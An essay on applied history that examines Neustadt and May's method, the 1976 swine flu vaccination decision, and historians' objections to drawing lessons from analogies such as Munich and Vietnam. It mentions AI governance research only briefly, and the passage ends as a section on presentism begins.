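# Historians' objections to applied history, and what they mean for AI governance research

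## What is applied history, and how does it turn a past case into advice?

Applied history is the "explicit attempt to illuminate current challenges and choices by analyzing historical ...". This is the best-known definition, and it comes from the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, which Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in 2016. Applied historians work mostly in policy schools, think tanks and some history departments. They write for people who have to decide something soon, such as whether to enter a war, how to stop a financial panic or what to do about a new disease.

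An academic historian starts with a past event or era and tries to explain what happened and why. An applied historian starts with a current predicament and searches the historical record for perspective, clues about what is likely to happen, and policies to try. The starting point affects what each of them finds. A scholar of the 1918 influenza pandemic can follow the evidence into hospitals, churches or army camps, while an official who opens the same archive during an outbreak wants to know whether 1918 is about to happen again. Allison and Ferguson compared the relationship between applied and academic history to that between medicine and biochemistry, but they partly withdrew the comparison. Scientists and practitioners respect each other, they wrote, whereas historians and policy practitioners live in "a culture of mutual contempt".

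A historical analogy is a claim that a present situation resembles a past one closely enough for the past one to guide judgement. President Lyndon Johnson used one when he compared Vietnam to the Munich crisis of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A lesson is a general rule or course of action that someone draws from past cases and offers for present use. In *The Historian and the Public Realm* (1992), his presidential address to the American Historical Association, William Leuchtenburg recalled Johnson's lesson from Munich, that leaders who shirk their responsibilities abroad only postpone their problems and make them worse. A precedent is a past case that someone cites only to show what people have done before or what can happen.

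Historians who distrust this kind of reasoning often complain that it ignores context and contingency. Context is the social, political, economic and intellectual conditions in which an event took place. Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on particular events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. Judging how contingent an outcome was requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a past event or choice had been different (for example, that Hitler would have backed down in 1938 if Britain had threatened war). Presentism means studying or judging the past through the concerns, concepts or values of the present. Anachronism means ascribing to people in the past ideas or knowledge they did not have, or choices they did not face. Whig history is history told as progress towards the present, with people sorted into those who helped and those who hindered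 it.

Historians try to settle such complaints by turning to primary sources, the records made by participants or dating from the time, and to secondary sources, the later accounts that scholars build from those records. The historiography of a subject is the body of historical writing on it, including its authors' disagreements. These terms matter to AI governance research, the study of the rules, institutions and agreements by which people might direct the development and use of AI, because its researchers borrow many of their precedents from nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

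### From Iowa to Harvard

The term "applied history" is older than the policy schools. Benjamin Shambaugh, a political scientist and historian who ran the State Historical Society of Iowa, coined it in 1909, and three years later the society began a publication series under that title. He had in mind fairly humble work: reference services for legislators, policy analysis, the care of public archives, and local history. The series ended in 1930, and the wider effort lost its funding during the Depression.

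Applied history came back in the 1970s with more prominent clients. Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American officials used history badly in foreign policy and would do better with more help from historians. In 1975 Peter Stearns and Joel Tarr started a doctoral programme in applied history at Carnegie Mellon University to train historians for jobs in public and private institutions. May taught a Harvard course on the uses of history with Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and in 1986 they turned it into *Thinking in Time*, which is still the movement's main handbook.

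May held that the profession most needed ways to address "directly, succinctly, and promptly" the needs of people who govern. Arthur Schlesinger, who had served in Kennedy's White House, replied that historians might do more good by writing the best history they could and trusting its influence to spread. The choice of audience also shaped what applied historians study. In *Of Hindsight and Foresight* (2024), Katrina Ponti, a historian of the early American republic who held one of Harvard's applied history fellowships, observed that Neustadt and May wrote for presidents and their circle during the Cold War, and that many of their successors still favour war, diplomacy, grand strategy and the presidency. She added that academic historians tend to regard applied history as a tool partisans use to cherry-pick episodes. She largely agreed with them, but argued that historians should take part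 anyway, because otherwise they would leave the work to those partisans.

Allison and Ferguson urged the 2016 presidential candidates to promise a White House Council of Historical Advisers, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which dates from just after the Second World War. Leuchtenburg mentions an earlier attempt, in which 21 historians led by Robert Kelley pressed a similar idea on President Carter. In their manifesto, Allison and Ferguson justify the council by pointing to a "history deficit". They argue that key decision-makers know alarmingly little about other countries' pasts or their own. Their example is George W. Bush, who in their view did not appear to grasp the difference between Sunni and Shiite Muslims when he chose to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

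A president could ask such a council whether a situation is unprecedented, how an earlier president handled something like it, how the leaders of another country remember what the United States did there, or what would have happened if some past action had not gone ahead. For the Islamic State, the armed group that then held much of Syria and Iraq, Allison and Ferguson had begun with a list of 50 earlier movements that they thought were similarly brutal and fanatical, including the Bolsheviks. They proposed to shorten the list by deciding which features of the group mattered most, such as its revolutionary politics or its belief in a coming apocalypse. That decision determines which cases an adviser studies, before any comparison begins. Choosing revolutionary politics, for example, leads to Russia in 1917, while choosing religion leads to other cases.

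The movement has since grown mainly in universities. Allison and Ferguson founded the Applied History Project at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2016, with money from the Stanton Foundation. It runs seminars, courses and the Ernest May fellowships for young scholars. Dutch historians started a *Journal of Applied History* in 2018. At an anniversary meeting held by the Hoover Institution and Harvard in 2026, Allison counted more than 600 professionals at more than 70 institutions in the network, about a dozen major centres, and 61 May fellows. These are a founder's figures, and people can join the network, which has a newsletter, without ever advising anyone. Ferguson told the meeting that his consultancy's forecasts prove the approach works, but conceded that governments still did not use it unless they came and asked. John Bew, a historian who had advised British prime ministers, said he had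 never been content with the idea of a council.

### The method

Neustadt and May designed their method for officials in a crisis, who tend to jump straight to what to do and use whatever analogy they happen to remember. Joe Donato, a historian at the US Army Center of Military History, describes the method in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024). The method consists of nearly a dozen "mini-methods", most of them simple enough to do on paper in an afternoon.

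Staff begin by listing what the decision-maker knows about the situation, what remains unclear, and what everyone presumes. The presumptions matter most, because people act on them without noticing that they hold them.

The next step is to test the analogies. Allison and Ferguson describe May's method, which is to write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper and list similarities in one column and differences in another. Under May's rule, anyone who cannot name at least three of each should consult a historian. One of the two used the method to compare the Europe of 1914 with the present rivalry between the United States and China, and found seven of each. He concluded that war within a decade was more likely than he had supposed, though still unlikely. He had to use his own judgement to get from the lists to a probability, because they don't show how much each similarity or difference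 matters.

The drill checks the reasoning behind a decision, which can be bad even when the decision is good. According to a review of their book in The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported Harry Truman's decision to send troops to Korea in 1950 but criticised the false analogies he drew from the past.

Next, the staff trace the history of the issue. David Reynolds, a historian at Cambridge, illustrated this step in the New Statesman with a story about Avram Goldberg, the head of a chain of grocery stores in New England. When a manager came to him in a panic, Goldberg said "Tell me the story" instead of asking what the problem was, and so learned what the problem really was. Neustadt and May made this a rule. The adviser draws a timeline back to the start of the issue, marks the turning points, and then asks, as a journalist would, who did what, where, and why. A related exercise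 called "placement" does the same for the people and organisations involved, on the theory that the events people have lived through shape what they now see and fear.

For the first of the two remaining tests, participants put odds on the outcomes they expect, or say how much of their own money they would bet. This reveals disagreements that words like "possible" hide. For the second, they ask what new evidence would make them change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it in 1976.

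These steps don't produce a recommendation unless the adviser can also explain why the earlier case turned out as it did and check that explanation against another case. May did this in a 2009 essay on the rise of China, which the manifesto presents as a model. Around 1900 Britain faced two rising powers, Germany and the United States, and within two decades it was Germany's enemy and on friendly terms with the United States. May thought culture could not explain the difference, because Britain and Germany were essentially similar in culture, values and institutions. He mostly blamed the Kaiser and his ministers, who found trouble abroad useful for keeping the public quiet at home, and he credited British leaders with coldly calculating that resisting the Americans would require too great a sacrifice. He drew a warning for China about using foreign policy to satisfy domestic needs, and an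 example for established powers of what they can gain by swallowing their pride. The advice depends on the explanation, so a historian who thinks that Germany's geography or alliances did more than its domestic politics to bring on the war would have to give China different advice from the same case.

The method also takes time, which officials lack. Reynolds called this its Achilles heel, because the authors recommended books and bibliographies to people who would never have time to read them. He thought online archives had since eased that problem but created another, because a hurried reader has trouble telling sound history from unsound.

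### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

A study of the American swine flu programme of 1976 is an example of applying the method to a comparison that frightened a government. Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, a physician at Harvard, reconstructed the decision from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), at the request of the health secretary who inherited the programme.

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported swine flu in four of the men, including the one who had died. Specialists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including about 500,000 in the United States, and hit young adults among the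 hardest. The virus had apparently circulated only in pigs since the late 1920s, so nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it.

By early March, thirteen soldiers had fallen sick and one had died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus and mostly fought it off, though officials of the time later put the number nearer 200. Investigators found no person-to-person spread anywhere else, whether in New Jersey, in other Army camps or abroad.

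The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent but kept their numbers to themselves. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that, for once, there was time to make a vaccine before it came. Manufacturers had to know within about two weeks whether to make it, because they grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and would normally have slaughtered the roosters by then. Russell Alexander, of the public health school at the University of Washington, asked at what point in the progress of the preparations and the disease the government should stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A reporter in the room remembered that nobody answered him.

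After that, each written estimate of the risk was higher than the last. On 13 March David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population of 213 million, as part of a programme he estimated would cost $134 million. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus of 1918 would return and "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population was twice the size. Mathews also sent colleagues copies of a new history of the 1918 pandemic and gave one to President Gerald Ford. On 24 March Ford appeared before the press with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million to inoculate "every man,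 woman, and child in the United States".

Vaccination began late, on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. More than 40 million civilians were vaccinated in eleven weeks, but the pandemic did not come. In November doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. The CDC later put the risk of the syndrome at eleven times the normal rate, which still meant only about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every two million.

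It is still disputed who brought the 1918 pandemic into the discussion. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the CDC. They wrote that the agency had deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with the much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that one of Mathews's staff had then raised 1918 with the White House. The documents only partly support this account. The figure of a million deaths did come from Mathews, but Sencer's own memorandum listed as its second "fact" that the new virus was related to the one that killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919, and the agency had mentioned 1918 to the press in February.

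Suppose that someone at the CDC had taken out May's sheet of paper on 10 March. It might have looked like this.

| Similar to 1918 | Different from 1918 |
|---|---|
| A virus of related type | One death among perhaps 500 infections |
| Spread from person to person | No spread beyond one camp |
| Few people under 50 with antibodies | Antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the sick |
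| Young, fit soldiers among the sick | A vaccine, and months in which to make it |

The analogy passes May's test comfortably, with four entries on each side, so the rule would not have led anyone to consult a historian. The right-hand column would still have been useful, because it separates two questions that Mathews treated as one: whether the virus would spread, and whether it would kill on the scale of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg noticed that separating them changes the odds. If the chance of spread was 2 per cent, and the chance that a spreading virus would be as deadly as in 1918 was also 2 per cent, then the chance of a second 1918 was 1 in 2,500. At 20 per cent for each, it was 1 in 25. Both figures are far from the certainty that "will" implies.

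Separating what the committee knew from what it presumed would have exposed more weak assumptions. The committee worried about one death in a dozen cases, but that counted only people recorded as sick. Among everyone who had caught the virus, the rate was closer to one in 500. The committee's members also presumed that a pandemic follows whenever a new flu strain appears in people, and one of them argued for action partly because this had always happened before. But good records covered only the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. The theory that pandemics arrive every eleven years, which a leading virologist had just set out in the *New York Times*, relied on three dates and put the next one in 1979. Even the link with 1918 was an inference. Richard Krause, who had just taken over the federal institute for infectious diseases, recalled in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that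 it was based on antibodies in survivors' blood and a belief that the old virus had passed into pigs in the Midwest.

A history of the issue, meaning flu vaccination as well as flu, might have turned up the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. When a state official in Minnesota searched the medical literature in November, he found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu shots. Nobody had warned Ford in March of serious side effects, and the vaccine's safety was one of the presumptions. "Placement" would have been awkward to carry out on one's own superiors, but it would have shown that Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had grown up hearing his father's stories of 1918, in which troops buried the dead of a Pennsylvania town.

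Alexander's question would have mattered most. An answer would have separated ordering the vaccine immediately, while there were eggs, from deciding later whether to inject it, by criteria that everyone had agreed on in advance. Without such criteria, there was nothing to review. In July, after months with no new case anywhere, Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. That was true, and it could have stayed true indefinitely. Most specialists by then thought the odds were falling every week, but nobody had stated a probability that could be revised down.

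Sencer's staff objected to stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop, flu takes only a few days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before the clinics opened. Alexander thought people would move fast once they saw the disease arrive in another city. Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking a military logistics officer how quickly the country could vaccinate itself, but no one followed up. The history of earlier pandemics could not settle the disagreement, which depended on the trucks, clinics and needles available in 1976.

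Ford also could not have learned from any comparison with 1918 whether the virus at Fort Dix would spread, or how severe it would be, since laboratories had no test for virulence. The comparison could not have given him the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome either, which became apparent only after millions of injections. Rough arithmetic suggests how much the decision depended on these missing numbers. Using Mathews's figure of a million deaths and the odds above, the expected toll of a second 1918 ranges from 400 to 40,000. At the rates measured afterwards, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about a hundred. Someone who thought the analogy very weak could therefore still reasonably have wanted the vaccine made, while someone who thought it fairly strong could reasonably have wanted to store the vaccine until the virus reappeared.

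The case is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote after the pandemic had failed to arrive, and they acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Neustadt and May then built Alexander's question into their handbook, so the handbook would be expected to fit the case. People who know the case equally well have also drawn different advice from it. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for deciding more than it had to in March and for leaving itself no occasion to reconsider. Sencer and Millar, writing when officials feared a pandemic of bird flu, granted that the decision to start immunising on the evidence from Fort Dix deserved serious debate, but concluded that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake.

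## Can a lesson from one event hold for another?

Sencer and Millar drew their rule about overreacting from the events of 1976 and offered it to officials who faced a different virus thirty years later. Many historians distrust that step, even when the person taking it knows the earlier case well. Joseph Stieb, a historian at the US Naval War College, explains why in *History Has No Lessons for You* (2024), an essay for people who make or study strategy. He uses the historian Sara Maza's definition of lessons as "neatly packaged axioms applicable to present and future circumstances", and adds that people draw them by analogy.

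Stieb does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A lesson carries over only if whatever produced the outcome in the old case is also at work in the new one.
2. Outcomes depend on context, and no two contexts are the same.
3. Outcomes also depend on contingencies, which do not recur in any regular way.
4. So nobody can count on getting the old outcome in the new case, and a lesson that promises it will mislead.

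In *The Landscape of History* (2002), the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis illustrates the premise about context with an example from the French historian Marc Bloch. A man walking on a mountain path makes a misstep and falls to his death. The same misstep in a meadow would at worst break his ankle. The mountain determines what the misstep leads to, though it doesn't cause the misstep. Someone who had only seen people trip in meadows might conclude that tripping does little harm, which would be badly wrong on the mountain.

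Stieb uses Gaddis's own definition of contingencies, "phenomena that do not form patterns". These include the choices of individuals who act for reasons known only to themselves, tiny differences at the start of a process that have huge effects later, and collisions between processes that are each predictable on their own. Stieb gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which depended on the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks depended on nineteen hijackers carrying out their plan, on the failures of American intelligence and on a good deal of luck. Al-Qaeda's rise had also depended on a series of events, including splits among jihadists and the defeat of jihadist groups in Egypt and Algeria in the 1990s.

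The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's title. No two contexts are the same, but a lesson fails only if they differ in a way that affects the outcome. Stieb himself writes only that the differences make it difficult to generalise. He also uses Gaddis's concept of contingencies but leaves out the continuities that Gaddis pairs with them. These are "patterns that extend across time", such as the fall in birth rates as economies develop and the tendency of empires to expand beyond their means. Gaddis thinks we can reasonably expect such patterns to continue. A historian who accepts both concepts has to ask how much of a given outcome came from continuities and how much from contingencies, and the answer will vary from case to case.

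### History as life's teacher

Thucydides, who wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, thought his book would be useful because human affairs stay much the same over time. According to the Belfer Center manifesto, Allison and Ferguson want their council's charter to include a translation in which future events will be of the same nature as past ones, or nearly so, "so long as men are men". In a 2013 column for the American Historical Association, the Georgetown historian John McNeill quotes a more cautious version, in which the future "must resemble if it does not reflect" the past. Both versions leave room for contexts to change, but Thucydides claims that enough stays the same for knowledge of one war to help in understanding another. As McNeill points out, Thucydides did not explain how to use that knowledge.

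For about two thousand years most educated Europeans at least paid lip service to the idea that history is life's teacher, or *historia magistra vitae* in Cicero's phrase. In an essay published in English as *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004), the German historian Reinhart Koselleck traced how the idea lost its influence. He begins with Friedrich von Raumer, a Prussian official who in 1811 was trying to talk a section head at the finance ministry out of printing money to pay the state's debts. When his arguments failed, Raumer, who knew that the ancient world had no paper money, asked the man whether he had forgotten what Thucydides wrote about the evils that too much of it had brought on Athens. The section head agreed that this was very important and gave way.

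According to Koselleck, belief in history's lessons depended on assuming that human nature stays the same and that circumstances change slowly enough for old examples to remain useful. Even the sceptics reasoned this way. Frederick the Great complained that examples teach nobody and that each generation has to commit its own follies, but he thought he had learned this from experience.

Both assumptions weakened in the second half of the eighteenth century. Koselleck first traces a change in German, as writers gradually dropped *Historie*, which mainly meant an account of events, in favour of *Geschichte*, which mainly meant the events themselves. *Geschichte* had usually been a plural, meaning a stock of separate stories from which readers could take examples. By the 1770s it was becoming a singular, meaning one History that included everything. People can compare separate histories, but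 they have nothing to compare with a single process that is still going on. Philosophers then described this process as progress, which made each stage unique.

The French Revolution seemed to prove them right. In 1797 the exiled writer Chateaubriand compared ancient and modern revolutions in the traditional way, and found that by nightfall events had overtaken what he had written during the day. The American historian Henry Adams later proposed a "law of acceleration" and concluded that a teacher could no longer tell people how to behave, only train them to react at most.

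Much of this explains why people stopped believing in lessons but gives no reason to think they were right. A change in German vocabulary can't show that two events are too different to compare. Acceleration is a better reason, because examples go out of date sooner when conditions change faster. But some conditions change more slowly than others. Raumer could have made his point honestly with the assignats, the paper currency of revolutionary France, which had become almost worthless only fifteen years earlier.

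People also kept drawing lessons from the past. Koselleck names Marx, Mazzini and Proudhon among the revolutionaries who tried to learn from earlier, failed revolutions. McNeill searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that the phrase "lessons of history" hardly appears in English at the start of the nineteenth century. Its use peaked for that century in 1848, a year of revolutions, and it became common again around the two world wars and in the 1960s. A phrase count is a poor measure of belief, but it suggests that English-speaking writers turned to the past most when events were moving fastest, the opposite of what one would expect from Adams's law. Koselleck himself rejected both extremes in later work, saying that people would be bored if everything repeated itself and helpless if everything were new (quoted in Klas-Göran Karlsson, *Lessons of History*, 2021).

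### From Iraq to Afghanistan

In 2007 President George W. Bush sent extra troops to Iraq, where they followed a counter-insurgency strategy. Such a strategy aims to defeat rebels by protecting the population and winning it over to the government. Violence fell sharply. General David Petraeus, who commanded the "surge", and other supporters of the strategy then used its partial success to argue for using it in Afghanistan.

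Stieb objects that the two countries were too different. Iraq had an urban insurgency and a modern society, while in Afghanistan the rebels were scattered across the countryside and the Taliban could take refuge across a poorly governed border. Afghanistan also had a weaker central government and a weaker sense of national identity. The American troops in Iraq had also been lucky, because Sunni communities were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq at the same time. Without this "Sunni awakening", he thinks, the troops might have made limited gains but could not have consolidated them.

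The case is a persuasive example of careless transfer but an odd argument against lessons in general, because Stieb explains the strategy's success in Iraq and Malaya in similar ways. Supporters of counter-insurgency like to cite the British victory over communist rebels in Malaya after the Second World War. Stieb replies that most of those rebels came from the Chinese minority, whom the British could easily isolate from the Malay majority. So on his account, the strategy worked in both countries partly because the insurgents could be cut off from most of the people around them. He doesn't propose a general rule, and two cases are too few to establish one. But they suggest that an adviser should have asked whether insurgents in Afghanistan could be isolated in the same way. Anyone who expected trouble there for this reason would have been applying knowledge from one war to another.

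It is harder to say which of the differences mattered, and May's two columns could not have settled that. One could blame the Taliban's return to power in 2021 on the border, the Afghan government, the terrain or the strategy itself. Specialists disagree even about Iraq. Some critics attribute the success of the surge to payments to insurgents. The historian Douglas Porch argues that the surge failed to make room for a political compromise, while Stieb thinks it did create opportunities for reconciliation. Anyone who wants a lesson for Afghanistan has to choose among these explanations first.

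### Munich and Vietnam in the Gulf

When Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Americans had two famous lessons to draw on, which seemed to contradict each other. They had learned from Munich to stop aggressive dictators early, and from Vietnam not to send half a million soldiers to a minor theatre to prop up a failing dictatorship. The Munich lesson had helped to cause the Vietnam War. In 1965 Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked President Johnson, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

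In 1990, opponents of a war over Kuwait compared it to Vietnam, while President George H. W. Bush compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Stieb concludes that because both lessons had some truth in them, they were mostly useless. McNeill noticed that people in Washington tend to take lessons from traumatic events in their own lifetimes, usually wars or diplomatic crises, as both sides did here. Hardly anyone there looks for lessons in the distant past or in slow social change.

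Jeffrey Record, a civilian adviser in Vietnam during the war, reached a different verdict in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (1998), because he spelled out the conditions under which each lesson applies. The Munich lesson applies to an aggressor who keeps expanding and has the power to do so. Ho Chi Minh led a small, poor country and had no imperial ambitions beyond Indochina, so Johnson's advisers were wrong to apply the lesson to him. Saddam was no Hitler either, but no local army could match his, and from Kuwait he could have invaded the neighbouring Saudi province or forced the Saudis to make concessions on oil.

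The main lesson that American leaders took from Vietnam was to stay out of other people's civil wars, especially long ones in places of little importance. That had no bearing on Kuwait, where one state had invaded another in a region full of oil. But American officers had also drawn lessons from Vietnam about how to fight. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, turned these into six tests for any use of force, including a vital interest, clear objectives and public support. The army had meanwhile moved many of its support units into the reserves, so that no president could start a major war without disrupting life at home. For the war over Kuwait, Bush called up 231,000 reservists, reluctantly asked Congress for its approval, and promised the public that the war would not drag on.

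In Record's account, Munich helped in deciding whether to fight and Vietnam in deciding how. This is a good answer to Stieb, though Record gave it seven years after a quick victory, when it was easy to see which parts of each analogy had fitted. His own forecast shows that dwelling on what makes a past case unique can mislead people as much as a false resemblance can. He thought the circumstances of Vietnam were so unusual that there were probably "no more Vietnams" waiting for the United States, since no other poor country had fighters as good as the Vietnamese communists. Within a decade American troops were fighting long insurgencies in both Afghanistan and Iraq.

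The analogy with Hitler did some harm, even though Stieb considers the Gulf War justifiable without it. It led Bush to exaggerate the threat and raise hopes that a limited war could not satisfy, so Saddam's survival felt like a failure and troubled American policy towards Iraq for the next decade. The analogy also hid an important difference. American Heritage's *What Does History Have to Say About the Persian Gulf* pointed out during the crisis that Hitler was astonished at how little his opponents did, while Saddam was astonished at how much his did. The victory then produced a misleading lesson of its own. Lawrence Freedman said in *The International Politics of the Gulf War* that the war seemed to be the first act of a new world order but was more like the last act of the old one.

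We can't be certain that either lesson changed Bush's mind. In his chapter on the Gulf War in Hal Brands and Jeremi Suri's 2016 collection on history and foreign policy, H. W. Brands asked whether Bush went to war because he remembered Munich or used Munich to justify a decision he would have made anyway. He concluded that it is "impossible to say", as quoted in War on the Rocks. There is better evidence that Vietnam affected how the war was fought, because officers who had served there, such as Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said openly that they meant to avoid repeating that war.

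### Specific or banal

Stieb also thinks that a highly specific lesson is of little use in a new case, while one general enough to apply everywhere is usually too obvious to need any history. He considers possible lessons of the Iraq War: don't invade countries that never attacked you, don't go in without a plan, don't attempt long-term nation-building. Nobody has to study the war to arrive at these. Worse, he says, they may encourage students to dismiss the people in charge as simply stupid and assume they would never make such blunders themselves.

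Gaddis had made a similar complaint about social scientists. He wrote that their general theories too often confirm the obvious when they are right, and are too often wrong when they go beyond it. His example is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who predicted in 1979 that hostility between the two superpowers would gradually diminish but that the two-power system would last a long time. Instead, hostility rose to dangerous levels in the early 1980s, and by the end of the decade the two-power system had nearly disappeared.

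Ben Bernanke's lessons from the Great Depression seem especially open to this objection, because most people could have guessed them. In a 2010 speech, he said that prosperity depends on financial stability, that governments must respond forcefully to severe crises, and that international crises need an international response. Bernanke had studied the Depression as an academic before he ran the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2008, and his actions in that crisis were not obvious. The Federal Reserve bought mortgage-backed securities, stretched its legal powers and helped foreign central banks. Allison and Ferguson, relying partly on his memoir, attribute these actions to his knowledge of the mistakes of the 1930s. If they are right, his detailed knowledge of the Depression helped him more than the three general lessons he later drew from it.

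Some lessons do seem to escape the dilemma. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compiled a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries and found that recessions caused by such crises last much longer than ordinary ones. In late 2008 and early 2009 they warned that American growth might be stunted for another five to seven years. Their lesson was not banal, since other economists expected a rapid recovery and disputed it, and it was general enough to apply to a new crisis. But they drew it from hundreds of events, whereas the lessons Stieb attacks usually come from one or two.

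A single event can still teach something specific if the lesson is only that a supposed rule is false. The swine flu of 1976 disproved the advisers' presumption that a new strain in people always brings a pandemic. Differences of context do not weaken this lesson, because the presumption was false whatever the reason the virus died out. But the lesson is modest, since an official who faces a new strain learns only that it may disappear, not how likely that is.

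The Vietnam lesson, as Record states it, falls somewhere in between. It has content, because governments have broken it and suffered heavy losses, and its conditions say where it applies. But people have to decide whether those conditions hold. Johnson's advisers could have agreed to stay out of civil wars in unimportant places and still gone into Vietnam, because they regarded the war as international aggression and thought vital interests were at stake. Record admits that presidents have used the word "vital" so freely that it no longer gives much guidance.

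### Replies to the argument

Stieb himself partly accepts one reply. He writes that if policymakers insist on having lessons, historians should encourage them to see lessons as cautious statements of probability. He quotes Senator J. William Fulbright, who said in 1966 that the value of history lies in its general indications of which kinds of policy are likely to succeed or fail. McNeill likewise thinks that a broad knowledge of history, which takes time to acquire, helps people judge the plausible range of outcomes. Karlsson argues that historians can say valuable things about the present without general laws, as long as they have regularities to rely on.

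This reply denies the premise that a lesson carries over only if the causes of the old outcome are all present again. It succeeds, because a policy can be likely to fail in many contexts without being certain to fail in any of them. But a single event cannot supply a probability, and an adviser who uses several has to decide which ones count. In their manifesto, Allison and Ferguson cite a study of 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75 per cent, ended in war. The same manifesto also contains a comparison with 1914, which led one of the two men to call war between the United States and China within a decade unlikely. Both statements can be true, because the 75 per cent figure is not limited to wars within a decade, but a president would take very different advice from them. To choose between them, the president would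 face the original problem of deciding how closely the old cases resemble the new one.

Henry Kissinger, who was a historian before he was secretary of state, held that history "teaches by analogy, not by maxims". In his view, it shows the consequences of actions in comparable situations, but each generation has to discover for itself which situations are comparable. He therefore rejects the assumption in Maza's definition that people who learn from the past come away with an axiom. The historian Robert Crowcroft defends a similar view in *Still the One and Only School of Statesmanship* (2019). He grants that the details of a case do not recur, but thinks that several roughly comparable cases can help officials ask better questions and test their assumptions.

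Kissinger's distinction between analogies and maxims works when officials use an analogy only to raise questions, but it does little for those who use one to reach a decision. Anyone who thought of Munich in August 1990 could sensibly ask whether Saddam would stop at Kuwait, however little Iraq resembled Germany. To conclude that he would not stop, they also had to believe that aggressors of his kind keep going, which is a maxim. Even calling two situations comparable requires some idea of which features matter. Crowcroft says that most political and strategic problems have recurred countless times. His argument doesn't need this claim, and Stieb disputes it. Crowcroft also points out that armed forces everywhere train on past campaigns, but this doesn't show that the practice works.

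Historians also make claims that a strict belief in the uniqueness of events would rule out. Ferguson has argued that anyone who says one thing caused another must also have a view of what would have happened without it. Gaddis agrees that historians reason this way all the time, and adds that without generalisation they would have nothing to say. Stieb reasons this way when he writes that the surge could not have consolidated its gains without the Sunni awakening. He can't observe an Iraq without the awakening, so he has to rely on general beliefs about how soldiers, insurgents and their neighbours behave. A historian who rejected all generalisation, on the grounds that differences of context and contingency leave nothing to carry from one case to another, couldn't explain anything.

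It does much less for someone who wants to apply a particular lesson. According to Gaddis, a historian who imagines a different past should change one thing at a time. A historian can reasonably ask whether Japan would have attacked Pearl Harbor if the United States had not cut off its oil. The question becomes useless if the Americans also reinforce the Philippines, ship French troops to Indochina and try to settle the war between Germany and the Soviet Union, because then no outcome is more probable than any other. Stieb follows this rule in his claim about Iraq, since he removes only the awakening. Petraeus's supporters in effect broke it when they moved the surge to Afghanistan, because they changed the country, the enemy, the border and the government at once.

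Gaddis therefore keeps his generalisations small. He argues that Stalin's dictatorship was insensitive to the effects of its actions abroad, but would not say so of every dictatorship. He offers the claim only as a basis for comparison with others. *Everyman His Own Philosopher of History* (2022) similarly recommends that people who work on foreign policy practise "applied historicism", which means being wary of large generalisations and valuing what is unique in each society.

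The British historian E. H. Carr thought that some causes do yield lessons, and illustrated this with an invented road accident. Robinson is crossing the road to buy cigarettes when Jones, driving drunk in a car with bad brakes, comes round a blind corner and kills him. Carr said that we can learn from the drink, the brakes and the corner, because dealing with them would prevent other deaths, but not from the cigarettes. Gaddis, who retells the story, finds the distinction muddled, since it is rational to say that Robinson was on that road because he smoked. Still, Carr's example shows what is wrong with the premise about contingency. Robinson's death was a fluke, but some of its causes also contribute to other accidents. No one could have identified those causes from his death alone. People know that drink matters because they have compared many crashes, and they have far fewer wars and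 pandemics to compare.

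## When is it a mistake to study the past through the present?

Comparing two pandemics requires describing both in the same terms, and an applied historian usually takes both the terms and the question from the present. Many historians would call this presentism and object to it on principle. In *In Defense of Presentism* (2022), the Harvard historian David Armitage suspects that most of his colleagues oppose presentism, whatever it means. He counts at least five meanings that historians give the word, then discusses eight more proposed by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Laurent Loison.

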